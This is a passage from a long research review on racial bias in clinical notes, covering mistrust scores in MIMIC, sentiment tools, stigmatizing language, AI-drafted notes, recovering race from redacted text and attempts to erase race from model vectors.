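|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 832 minutes (p = 0.005) | 200 minutes (p = 0.12) |
| High and low noncompliance score | 2,580 minutes (p < 0.001) | 650 minutes (p = 0.001) |
| High and low autopsy score | 1,559 minutes (p < 0.001) | 245 minutes (p = 0.059) |
| High and low negative sentiment | 570 minutes (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.241) |

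Some of these figures are uncertain. The same paper also gives the racial gap in vasopressor time as 106 minutes, and the shorter paper gives gaps in ventilation time of 2,150 minutes by mistrust and 550 by race.

The researchers suggest that mistrust may contribute to the racial gap in treatment, since dividing patients by noncompliance score produces a treatment gap about three times as large. But this comparison favors the score because the division puts the most extreme tenth of patients in one group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups differ by about 2 standard deviations in noncompliance score, compared with about 0.09 between Black and White patients.

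By a rough calculation, if 2 standard deviations of mistrust correspond to 2,580 minutes of ventilation, then 0.09 standard deviations correspond to about 120 minutes. Even if the whole association were causal, mistrust as this score measures it would explain about a seventh of the 832-minute racial gap. A more direct test would measure how much of the treatment gap remains between Black and White patients with the same mistrust score, but neither paper reports one.

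### Mistrust or sedation?

A long period of ventilation could itself raise the noncompliance score, so the association between them may not mean that mistrust leads to longer ventilation. Doctors often sedate patients on ventilators, and staff may tie their wrists loosely to stop them pulling out the breathing tube. A sedated patient is not alert, and someone waking up with a tube in the throat may be agitated. In the model, the absence of alertness and the presence of agitation are the two strongest signs of noncompliance. The model uses items from the whole stay, including those recorded during ventilation.

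Boag and colleagues considered the related objection that the scores might simply measure how sick patients were. They found correlations of at most 0.086 between the mistrust scores and two standard severity scores, OASIS and SAPS II. This suggests that the mistrust scores don't simply measure severity on arrival, but OASIS and SAPS II summarize the first day in intensive care and cannot capture sedation a week later. Patients in the top quarter of noncompliance scores were also about three times as likely to die in the hospital as those in the bottom quarter (13.7% against 4.4%).

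Resuscitation decisions give another reason to doubt that the noncompliance score measures mistrust. If mistrustful patients and families resist limits on treatment, high scorers should be less likely to have a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order. In a model that combined all three scores with race, age and other variables, higher autopsy scores went with fewer such orders (a weight of −0.44), but higher noncompliance scores went with more (+0.27). The noncompliance result contradicts the mistrust theory but would be unsurprising if the score partly identifies unresponsive, dying patients.

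The noncompliance score better predicts who leaves the hospital against medical advice, which is the patient's own decision. Adding the score to a model with age, sex, insurance and length of stay raised the AUC from 85.9% to 86.9%, while adding race instead raised it to 86.1%. The improvement is small and may be partly circular. Staff could write "noncompliant" in a discharge summary because the patient had left against advice, and the score is trained on that word.

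Researchers could separate these explanations better by using only chart items recorded before ventilation began. They could also compare patients who had received the same amount of sedation.

### Whose opinion do the measures record?

All three measures depend on what staff wrote or did, including their decisions to call a patient "noncompliant" or use restraints. If staff judged the same behavior more harshly in Black patients, those patients could score higher for mistrust without being less trusting. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) found words such as "noncompliant" more often in notes about Black patients at a Chicago hospital. Boag and colleagues acknowledge that a patient may be noncompliant because a prescription costs too much.

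If all three scores measured mistrust, they should correlate with one another. The noncompliance and autopsy scores correlate at 0.262, some of which may come from their shared inputs. Negative sentiment correlates with the other two at only 0.058 and 0.044, no more strongly than it does with severity of illness. The researchers recommend treating the scores as a collective proxy because no single score captures mistrust fully, but averaging them would help only if each measured mistrust to some degree.

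Surveys suggest that mistrust itself differs by race and ethnicity. *Medical Mistrust*, a review of how researchers use the term, reports consistently higher mistrust among people of color than among White people and links it to past and present mistreatment. In a survey of patients with liver cancer, *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health* found high mistrust in 14.2% of Black patients, 3.3% of Hispanic patients and 0.7% of White patients.

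The noncompliance and sentiment scores therefore differ in the expected direction, but staff opinion or the use of restraints could produce a gap in the same direction. The shorter paper says a patient survey would be the gold standard. Researchers could survey a random sample of new patients and use the answers to correct the score gap, as described earlier for fatigue.

Some later work treats the finding as settled. *Write It Like You See It* (2022), a study of race and clinical notes, states that notes "have revealed" lower trust in physicians among Black patients at the end of life, apparently referring to this project. No independent team seems to have reproduced the mistrust scores or tested them against patients' answers about trust, although the code is public in the repository *Race and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*. Boag's master's thesis, *Quantifying racial disparities in end-of-life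 care* (2018), found racial gaps in treatment in a second database, which supports the treatment finding but not the claim that the scores measure mistrust.

### Sentiment tools on clinical notes

The sentiment measure has received more scrutiny because many researchers use the same tools. Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019), in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*, tested Pattern and five other tools on 793,725 MIMIC notes. The tools based on word lists typically recognized only 5% to 20% of the words. One list counted "right" and "soft" as positive, although they appeared in phrases such as "right arm" and "soft tissue". It also counted "bs" as negative, presumably as a vulgar term, although clinicians use it for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar.

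The six tools agreed only weakly, but Pattern's scores contained information about patients' health. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, the odds of death on the same day were 0.09 times as high for entirely positive text as for entirely negative text. So a more negative score may simply mean that the patient was dying, which is a serious problem for a mistrust measure applied to end-of-life patients.

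Tools designed for medicine can match human labels more closely than general-purpose tools. *Negativity and Positivity in the ICU* (Kennedy, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) compared several tools with human labels on 1,493 note fragments. Three general-purpose tools, including Pattern, correlated with the labels at 0.28 to 0.46. The researchers' own tools, a list of 175 clinical phrases and a trained language model, correlated at 0.62 to 0.84.

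That success was partly due to the choice of text, since every fragment contained at least one phrase from the list. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same list on longer notes. The list classified only 35% of physicians' notes correctly, while clinical language models reached 82%. These percentages come from just 17 notes, the only physicians' notes on which all five clinicians in the study agreed.

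Clinicians often disagree about a note's sentiment. Nagoor and colleagues asked the five clinicians whether the writer of each of 300 notes seemed to believe that the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or gave no indication. Their agreement was slight, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All five chose the same answer for only 32 notes. The question concerned the patient's outlook, so even a tool that answered it perfectly would not measure the writer's attitude toward the patient, let alone the patient's trust in the writer.

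Researchers disagree about what sentiment scores mean. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* describes sentiment as clinicians' impressions of patients or attitudes toward them. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) are more cautious in *From Sentiment to Signal*, noting that a score can use only what clinicians wrote, not what they think. They also warn that language about comfort care often follows a decision to stop treatment. In the mistrust study, sentiment could therefore be a result of the treatment decisions it was supposed to explain.

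The racial gap in sentiment is not consistent across studies either. McCoy and colleagues used Pattern on 20,859 discharge notes from general medical units at another Boston hospital and found no significant difference between Black and White patients, but their estimates are compatible with a gap as small as the one in MIMIC. In a smaller set of psychiatric notes, negative sentiment was 0.16 standard deviations higher for Black patients, a borderline result. The gap was slightly reversed in Markowitz's counts of negative emotion words in MIMIC notes, so even its direction may depend on the word list and the controls.

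Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, tried to check whether differences in sentiment indicate bias. In 12,905 outpatient notes, they found more negative adjectives and more words for fear and disgust in those about Black patients than in those about White patients. They then asked 27 clinicians how strongly such differences would suggest racial bias. The average ratings were 8.6 out of 10 for negative adjectives and 8.1 for fear and disgust words.

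But the clinicians rated descriptions of the word categories, not passages from the notes. Their examples of negative adjectives included "unkind" and "stupid", which would be alarming in a medical record. The fear and disgust category also includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress". In a diabetes note, these words may refer to a test result, a drug reaction or a symptom.

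## Doubting and negative language in notes about Black patients

A sentiment tool counts any unpleasant word, whether it describes a patient's character or a test result. Other researchers search notes only for language in which a clinician doubts, blames or belittles the patient. They compare the text before a model turns it into a score for fatigue or mistrust. Racial differences in the text could produce a score gap even without a label gap.

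The largest of these studies, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), covers 13,065,081 notes about 1,537,587 patients. Only 0.82% of the notes contained a term that undermined the patient's credibility, but after adjustment the odds of such a term were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients.

### Thirteen million notes

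The notes date from 2016 to 2023 and come from one mid-Atlantic US health system with five hospitals and many outpatient practices. Physicians, trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote them in emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynecology.

Beach and colleagues looked for two kinds of doubt. A clinician can question a patient's sincerity, with words such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant" or by mentioning drug seeking or malingering (faking an illness). A clinician can also question a patient's competence, usually by calling the patient a "poor historian", meaning someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness. The researchers also looked for the compliment "good historian".

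A plain word search would not work, because "he insists he has stopped drinking" expresses doubt and "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not. At least two reviewers therefore classified each of 2,337 excerpts containing the terms. The researchers used most of these to train Clinical BERT, a language model that had already learned from MIMIC notes, and kept 10% for testing. The resulting detectors were right 92% of the time. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.89, where

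F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged excerpts that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's excerpts that the detector flags. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

The table gives adjusted odds ratios, with White patients as the comparison group. For terms this rare, an odds ratio of 1.29 means the term appears about 29% more often.

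| Patients | Doubts sincerity | Doubts competence | Either kind of doubt | Praises competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.74 | 0.95 (not significant) | 0.85 | 1.30 |

The gap between Black and White patients is consistent across the columns but small in absolute terms. By the study's counts, doubting terms appear in 1.09% of notes about Black patients and 0.72% of notes about White patients, a difference of about four notes in a thousand. After adjustment, the difference is closer to two in a thousand. For Hispanic patients, the differences for the two kinds of doubt go in opposite directions and roughly cancel. Doubting terms are therefore unlikely to explain the fatigue score, which was higher for Hispanic patients than for Black patients.

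Beach and colleagues argue that these explicit terms are the visible part of a larger pattern. Clinicians can also convey doubt by putting a patient's words in quotation marks, or by writing "she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache". The 2025 study left such phrasing out because it often carries no doubt. An earlier study by some of the same researchers did count it. That study found up to 50% higher odds of hearsay phrasing and other stigmatizing language in notes about Black patients at an internal medicine clinic, according to *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024), a review of nine early studies.

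Unlike the other groups of terms, mentions of drug seeking were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else, after adjustment. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid the phrase for Black patients because they know the stereotype. If so, clinicians can change their wording without changing their opinion, and the absence of flagged terms would be weak evidence that they are unbiased.

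### Other hospitals and other word lists

Two studies from 2022 had already found racial differences using lists of more openly negative terms. Sun and colleagues searched 40,113 notes recording patients' histories and physical examinations for 15 descriptors, such as "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant". They found at least one negative descriptor for 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.54 (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24).

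That is far above the 1.29 in the credibility study, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the Chicago descriptors concern what a patient did, such as refusing a treatment, not whether the clinician believed the patient. Sun and colleagues also used a model with a separate baseline for each patient, which tends to give odds ratios further from 1 than the population averages Beach and colleagues estimated.

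*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) studied 48,651 admission notes from one academic medical center. It took its stigmatizing terms from published language guidelines for diabetes, substance use and chronic pain. Stigmatizing language appeared in 2.5% of notes, and the share was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. The gap was about 2 points among patients with diabetes or a substance use disorder, and 1 point among those with chronic pain.

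The 2.5% is hard to reconcile with the study's word counts. "Failure" is on the list and appeared 25,899 times, presumably most often in "heart failure". The researchers must therefore have counted only some uses or some terms when they flagged notes, and the racial gap depends on those flags.

Differences by sex and age are less consistent than those by race. In Chicago, women's odds of having a negative descriptor were 0.76 times men's, and the odds for patients aged 45 to 64 were 1.40 times those for patients over 65. Himmelstein and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women overall, although women with a substance use disorder were 1.1 points less likely than men with one to have a stigmatizing note. In their full sample, the probability rose by 0.03 points with each year of age. At that rate, a 65-year-old would be about 1.2 points more likely than a 25-year-old to have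 a stigmatizing note, a larger gap than that between Black and White patients. But the probability fell with age among patients with a substance use disorder and hardly changed among patients with diabetes. The overall rise may be because older patients more often have diabetes, the condition with the most flagged notes.

*Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) examined 206,248 notes about 18,646 patients at two hospitals. Stigmatizing language appeared in the notes of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients. Positive language was also more common for Black patients, at 64.9% compared with 58.6% for White patients.

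| Odds ratio, Black compared with White patients | Stigmatizing language | Positive language |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| Adjusted for age, marital status, insurance and language | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Also adjusted for features of the pregnancy and birth | 1.16 | 1.20 |

With the fuller adjustment, the gap in positive language is as large as the gap in negative language. Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that clinicians may overcorrect for their biases, though they know of no direct evidence for this in health care. A simpler possibility is that staff wrote more about Black patients. The study measured whether each kind of language appeared anywhere in a patient's notes, so more text would raise both figures. The odds ratios were similar for short and long hospital stays, but length of stay is only a rough guide to how much staff wrote.

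The study provides little evidence about credibility, since its detector found doubts about only 16 patients and had an F1 of 0.6 for that category. The data on race are also uncertain, because race was missing from the record for 45% of patients and the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of stigmatizing language, as Barcelona and colleagues found when they compared the early studies. Hulchafo and colleagues count "declines epidural" as positive because it presents the patient as making a decision, but a more recent list of stigmatizing terms, used in a study of AI-drafted notes, includes "declines".

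### What adjustment removes

In the credibility study, the odds ratio for Black patients was 1.55 before adjustment. It fell to 1.46 when Beach and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 when they also adjusted for substance use disorders, severe mental illness, the department and the writer's role. The adjustments account for almost half of the original excess.

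Department could explain part of the difference in doubting language between notes about Black and White patients. Emergency notes made up 17.6% of the notes about Black patients and 9.5% of those about White patients. In an invented example where doubting terms appear in 2% of emergency notes and 0.6% of other notes, whatever the patient's race, the overall rates would be 0.85% for Black patients and 0.73% for White patients. That is a ratio of 1.15, even though no department wrote differently about the two groups. Comparing notes within each department removes this effect.

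Adjusting for diagnoses is riskier, because clinicians decide which diagnoses to record. A substance use disorder was recorded for 16.6% of the notes about Black patients and 9.3% of those about White patients. If clinicians are quicker to record the disorder in Black patients, the adjustment hides part of the unequal treatment. Sun and colleagues raise the same concern about insurance and other illnesses, which can result from inequality, so they also report an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.84.

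Beach and colleagues adjusted for the writer's role (senior physician, trainee or other clinician) but not for the individual writer. Their result therefore does not show that the same clinician writes differently about Black and White patients, because clinicians who often write "poor historian" might happen to see more Black patients. Himmelstein and colleagues grouped notes by author and found almost no variation between authors in how often they used stigmatizing language, which makes it unlikely that a few people produced the gap in the hospital they studied.

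None of the studies can adjust for what happened between clinician and patient. A patient described as having refused a drug may well have refused it. Even then, as Sun and colleagues point out, "noncompliant" can make an obstacle such as cost sound like the patient's fault. Beach and colleagues acknowledge that "poor historian" may reflect a clinician's failure to communicate well with a Black patient, as well as disbelief.

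Himmelstein and colleagues repeated their analysis with the neutral terms that the guidelines recommend as alternatives, and found no racial pattern. If staff only had more to record about diabetes or drug use in Black patients, the neutral terms should have been more common as well. The result suggests that the difference is in word choice rather than subject matter, at least for terms that have a neutral alternative.

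Staff may copy one clinician's "poor historian" into later notes without forming their own opinion of the patient, and a count of notes treats each copy as a new instance. Differences in how often staff copy text could therefore widen or narrow the measured gap.

### Errors in the detectors

A detector of stigmatizing language is also a model trained on notes. It is trained to predict reviewers' judgments of excerpts, which are a proxy for the attitude the wording conveys. If it makes more mistakes on notes about one racial group, it can produce a false racial gap in the measurements or hide a real one.

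Beach and colleagues assume, without testing it, that their detectors are equally accurate for every group. They reason that errors would then make the true gap look smaller. This follows from the assumption, because missing the same share of doubting notes in each group leaves the ratio between groups unchanged, and an equal rate of false alarms moves it towards 1.

Detectors of doubting language built from ClinicalBERT may inherit racial associations from it. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) put different combinations of race and gender into 98 sentence templates from real clinical text and measured how the model's predicted words changed. Of the statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the patterns in the MIMIC notes, and for Black patients the figure was 80%. The model therefore has racial associations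 that it did not simply copy from its training notes. The audit does not establish whether these associations survive further training and affect the detection of doubt.

In *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) tested detectors on sentences from MIMIC discharge summaries and compared the error rates for each racial group with those for the median group. Among detectors trained on thousands of labeled sentences, the share of stigmatizing sentences found differed by up to 6.4 percentage points, and the false alarm rate by up to 4.3 points. The share found differed by up to 5.1 points by sex and 10.8 points by age. General-purpose language models given only instructions and a few examples had smaller racial differences, at most 1.5 points in the share found and 1.9 points in the false alarm rate.

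These figures are uncertain because some groups were very small. The whole dataset contains 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, so a test set of 1,000 sentences would include about 14, and one mistake would change that group's detection rate by 7 points. With samples this small, even a perfectly fair detector would be expected to show differences larger than 2 points.

A rough calculation suggests that such errors could account for about a third of the 29% excess for Black patients, but not all of it. The calculation assumes that 64% of the sentences containing a listed term are truly stigmatizing in each of two groups, as in the dataset overall. In one group, the detector finds 88% of the stigmatizing sentences and has a 6% false alarm rate. In the other, both rates are higher by the largest differences that Chen and colleagues observed. The detector would then flag 58.5% of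 the first group's sentences and 64.1% of the second's, a ratio of 1.10. The errors could equally well have hidden part of a larger gap, because the published comparison gives the size of the differences but not their direction.

Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, tested a detector of stigmatizing language on notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients and on notes about other patients. Its false alarm rates for the two groups differed by 15.8 points. Using a separate cutoff for each group reduced the difference to 6.7 points with little change in accuracy. Much of the problem involved misgendering, which Xue and colleagues counted as stigmatizing. When they excluded it, the difference with separate cutoffs was 3.0 points.

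### Effects on readers

Whatever its cause, this language can influence the next clinician who reads the note. Researchers can test this experimentally by changing the wording while keeping the patient's condition the same.

Sun and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Anna Goddu and colleagues in 2018, in which medical providers read one of two versions of a chart note about a hypothetical patient with sickle cell disease. In the United States, this painful blood disorder mostly affects Black people. Providers who read the stigmatizing version viewed the patient's pain more negatively and planned less aggressive pain treatment. Himmelstein and colleagues cite other experiments in which clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for a patient called a "substance abuser" than for one described as having a substance use disorder.

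These experiments support a causal effect of wording. However, the Chicago group describes the language in the sickle cell note as explicitly stigmatizing, so the experiments do not show how a doctor would respond to a single word such as "insists" in a long record, which is closer to what Beach and colleagues counted.

Language models do respond to a single sentence. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one neutral case description each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then inserted up to 21 phrases expressing doubt, blame or contempt, without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. For example, they replaced "still has 10/10 pain" with a statement that the patient was insisting the pain was 10/10. Nine language models chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most restrictive to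 100 for the most comprehensive.

All nine models chose less intensive treatment when the description included stigmatizing language. One such sentence was enough to change decisions, and the effect grew with more phrases. Longer reasoning reduced the effect somewhat. Having the models first rewrite the description in neutral terms helped less, even though the instructions defined each type of stigmatizing language.

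The experiment used only one case per condition, and less intensive treatment is not always worse. Still, it shows how wording could affect care. If notes about Black patients contain more of this language, a model that recommends treatment from notes could recommend less intensive treatment for them on average, even if their medical facts were the same and the model had no information about race.

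### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe might weaken this pattern, because the clinician no longer writes the first draft. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed at outpatient clinics in California. A list of 251 terms flagged 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions, so clinicians' edits added more flagged language than they removed.

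The individual edits are more informative than the totals, which overstate the amount of stigma. "Control" alone made up more than a third of the flagged terms in the drafts, and it probably often referred to blood sugar or blood pressure.

| Term | Times clinicians added it | Times clinicians removed it |
|---|---|---|
| states | 1,176 | 67 |
| apparently | 853 | 8 or fewer |
| declined | 593 | 229 |
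| refused | 109 | 12 |
| control | 831 | 1,101 |
| believes | 481 | 619 |
| unsure | 252 | 474 |

The terms clinicians added most often, "states" and "apparently", can present the patient's account as hearsay. Clinicians also added "unreliable", "adamant" and "poor historian", though only 11 to 13 times each. Some of this may be ordinary medical style, since doctors learn to distinguish what a patient reports from what they observe. Even so, clinicians can add doubting language to a note after the software has drafted it.

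Zhou and colleagues did not compare patients by race, sex or age, and no published study seems to have measured whether stigmatizing language in AI drafts differs by race. Their paired design would suit a comparison by race well because the AI draft describes the same conversation without the clinician's wording. Researchers could check whether clinicians add "apparently" more often when the patient is Black. That would come closer to isolating the clinician's choice of words than any adjustment for department or diagnosis.

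Drafts could also differ between groups for technical reasons. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, warns that speech recognition errors may make notes less faithful for underrepresented groups of speakers. Evidence is limited because most evaluations of AI scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, as *Beyond Time Saved* notes. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but the summaries were worse when patients switched languages during the visit. A score learned from such notes could differ between groups because of transcription errors, even if clinicians treated everyone alike.

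## Recovering race from notes with racial terms removed

A model can use every word in a note to guess a patient's race, including doubting terms, though these appear in only about one note in a hundred and would rarely help. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues deleted racial terms from nurses' notes at two hospitals and trained models to distinguish Black patients from White patients using the remaining text. The best model had an AUC of 83% on notes from MIMIC and 78% on notes from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. A model can therefore still use race when it is left out of the inputs.

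### Deleting the racial terms

The MIMIC data had 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 patients, 10% of them Black. The Columbia data had about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients, 20% of them Black. Both sets included newborns in intensive care as well as adults.

To decide what to delete, the researchers trained a simple model to predict race from word counts. They reviewed its most predictive words and picked out those that named a race: African-American, African, Black, Creole, Caucasian and White. They deleted every occurrence of these words, so "white count" and "black stool" would have lost a word too. The Columbia notes also contained private details, so the researchers removed area codes, the names of some hospitals and places such as Harlem and Jamaica.

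The best model combined a logistic regression with a set of decision trees. It pooled all of a patient's notes and used only word counts. Its AUC stayed above 70% in every subgroup tested, including newborns and patients with diabetes or obesity. An earlier study of MIMIC notes reached only 62%, but it tried to separate White patients from everyone else. Adam and colleagues think that mixing such different groups made the task harder.

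An AUC of 83% is still far too low to reliably identify an individual patient's race. If 10% of patients are Black, as in MIMIC, and the scores follow bell curves, then among the tenth of patients the model rates most likely to be Black, a little over 40% would actually be Black.

Other parts of the medical record also contain information about race. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* reports an average AUC of 72% for predicting children's race or ethnicity from only the sleep-related keywords in 111,078 primary care notes. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race from vital signs alone.

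### Which words gave race away

The table groups some of the words with the most weight in the logistic regressions, along with two words that express a judgment.

| Kind of word | More typical of Black patients | More typical of White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), ruddy, pale, rash |
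| Religion, language and family | baptist, bible, members (as in "family members") | russian, kosher, hebrew, husband |
| Judgment | difficult, demanding | |

Some of these differences would appear even in accurate notes. Sickle cell disease and high blood pressure are more common among Black Americans, so notes about Black patients should mention these conditions more often. "Mongolian", which had the largest weight in MIMIC, presumably comes from "Mongolian spot", a harmless blue-gray birthmark common in babies with darker skin.

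The other skin words are more worrying because nurses should record redness, bruising and paleness in any patient, but these signs can be harder to see on dark skin. Reviews have also found few pictures of dark skin in dermatology textbooks. Many intensive-care patients cannot move and are at risk of pressure sores, so an unnoticed red patch could become a serious wound. The notes alone can't establish whether nurses missed such injuries in Black patients. Researchers would have to compare the notes with careful skin examinations of the same patients.

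The redaction also left in words about religion, language and family. "Husband" appeared more often in White women's notes, partly because White women were more likely to be married. But even among married women in MIMIC, it appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

The judgment words are the hardest to interpret. "Difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients in MIMIC. Some of that difference comes from "difficult stick" (2.4% against 1.1%), which means a nurse had trouble getting a needle into a vein. "Very difficult", which may describe either a patient or a procedure, appeared for 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. At Columbia, "demanding" appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

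Words like "difficult" and "demanding" may indicate how nurses see their patients, but they contribute almost nothing to predicting race. The AUC of a yes-or-no feature is 50% plus half the difference between the groups' rates. "Difficult" alone would therefore have an AUC of 51.5%, and "demanding" 50.4%.

The model could still recover race without the most predictive words, but less accurately. Removing the common skin terms lowered the MIMIC AUC from 83% to 76%. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 73%.

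Words that each weakly predict race can together predict it well. If 160 unrelated words each separated the groups only as well as "difficult" does, a model that combined them would have an AUC of about 73%. Real words carry overlapping information, so a model would need more than 160, but nursing notes contain tens of thousands of different words. Removing a longer list of terms is therefore unlikely to prevent a model from recovering race.

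### Could physicians tell?

The researchers also asked 42 physicians to read ten redacted MIMIC notes, half of them about Black patients, and to guess each patient's race. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and they described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. They were right about 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients, mainly because they tended to guess White. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time, though they gave just 43 such answers.

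The comparison between the physicians and the model was unfair. The researchers had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model did no better than chance on this set either. The model had also trained on thousands of patients whose race was labeled, while the physicians had no examples to learn from.

The survey does support the narrower point that a physician who checks a redacted note, or a list of the words that most influenced a model, probably won't notice that the text reveals race. Medical images pose the same problem. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that models could predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which human experts are not generally thought able to do.

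### The invented treatment

A model that can predict race causes harm only if it uses that information badly. Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and an imaginary treatment to test whether a model might do so.

1. They took the redacted notes of all 2,014 Black adults in their MIMIC data and of 2,014 White adults chosen at random.
2. They assigned an imaginary condition to half of the patients at random, so that it was equally common in both groups.
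3. They gave an imaginary treatment to patients with the condition, but less often if the patient was Black. For a disparity of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it.
4. They trained a logistic regression on four-fifths of the patients to predict who got the treatment. Its inputs were the word counts and whether the patient had the condition, but not race.
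5. They compared the model's recommendations for Black and White patients in the remaining fifth. They repeated the procedure 100 times at each level of disparity.

A 10-point disparity in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point disparity produced a gap of nearly 10.

In both cases about a third of the disparity survived, which is roughly what one would expect from the amount of racial information in the notes. Suppose the notes imply a probability p that a patient is Black. For an eligible patient, the best prediction of treatment is then

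0.80 − 0.10 × p.

If we again assume bell curves, and race can be predicted from the notes with an AUC of 83%, p averages about 67% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. The predictions then average 73.3% for Black patients and 76.7% for White patients, a gap of 3.3 points. The close match may be partly luck, because a model trained on about 3,200 patients will not find the best possible prediction.

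If the model had received race as an input, the best prediction would have reproduced the full 10 points. Redaction therefore removed about two-thirds of the bias in this experiment and left about a third.

The treatment had to be imaginary for the experiment to show how the bias reached the model. The condition was assigned at random, and only the condition and race affected who got the treatment. Apart from accidental patterns, the notes could help predict treatment only by revealing race. A consistent gap therefore shows that ordinary nursing notes contain enough racial information for a model to learn a biased decision from them.

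The simulation cannot show how large the effect would be for a real treatment. Real notes describe pain, allergies and severity of illness, which are legitimate predictors of treatment. A real model could give weight to "sickle" because patients with sickle cell disease need strong painkillers, and a racial difference in its recommendations might then be medically correct. The researchers also built the unequal treatment into the data, so the result is not evidence that doctors undertreat Black patients. They rely on other research for that, including a review that found Black patients about 30% less likely than White patients to receive painkillers for acute pain in emergency departments.

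The simulation also does not explain the gap in fatigue scores, because its model copied a racial difference already in the training label, and the fatigue study's label had no such difference.

### Removing race inside the model

Researchers can try to remove information about race from a model's internal representation instead of deleting words from the notes. A language model turns a note into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its answer from them. To find out whether a vector contains information about race, researchers train a separate small model, called a probe, to predict race from it.

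One way to remove the information is gradient reversal. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its errors, which the network calculates from a quantity called the gradient. Gradient reversal adds a second, smaller network, the adversary, which learns to predict race from the vector. When the adversary's corrections pass back into the main model, the method flips their sign. The main model's weights then move in the direction that makes race harder to predict. In effect, the main model minimizes

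error on its task − λ × the adversary's error,

where λ sets how much importance to give to hiding race.

Chance-level accuracy by an adversary is only weak evidence that a demographic attribute has been removed from a model's vectors, because the adversary may have failed to detect it. In the experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, but classifiers trained afterward on the finished vectors could still partly recover the attribute.

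Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training, which also gave disappointing results in an early study of clinical notes. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on MIMIC notes with an adversary designed to predict attributes such as ethnicity, gender and insurance. They then used the model's vectors for 57 clinical prediction tasks. The adversary did little to reduce the number of statistically significant differences in performance between groups.

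Linear erasure changes the finished vectors instead. LEACE, one such method, removes the direction in which the average vectors of two groups differ, while changing the vectors as little as possible. The two groups then have the same average vector, so a linear probe such as logistic regression, which can only use a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, cannot beat a constant guess on the data LEACE was fitted to.

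A more flexible probe may still succeed. Suppose that after erasure one number in the vector is −2 or 2 for patients in one group and −1 or 1 for patients in the other. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe learns nothing from it, but a probe that ignores the minus signs can tell the groups apart perfectly.

### Hidden in one vector, readable in another

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University (2026) applied gradient reversal to a language model that summarizes hospital stays from MIMIC discharge notes. They were concerned that a hospital might restrict access to the notes but store the vectors for searching or monitoring, and that someone with access to the vectors could then infer the private information the restriction was meant to protect.

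They tested two vectors that a hospital might keep. The first is the model's internal state at the last token before it writes the summary. The second is the average of its internal states across all the tokens it has read. The probes classified recorded race into five categories on a balanced test set, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

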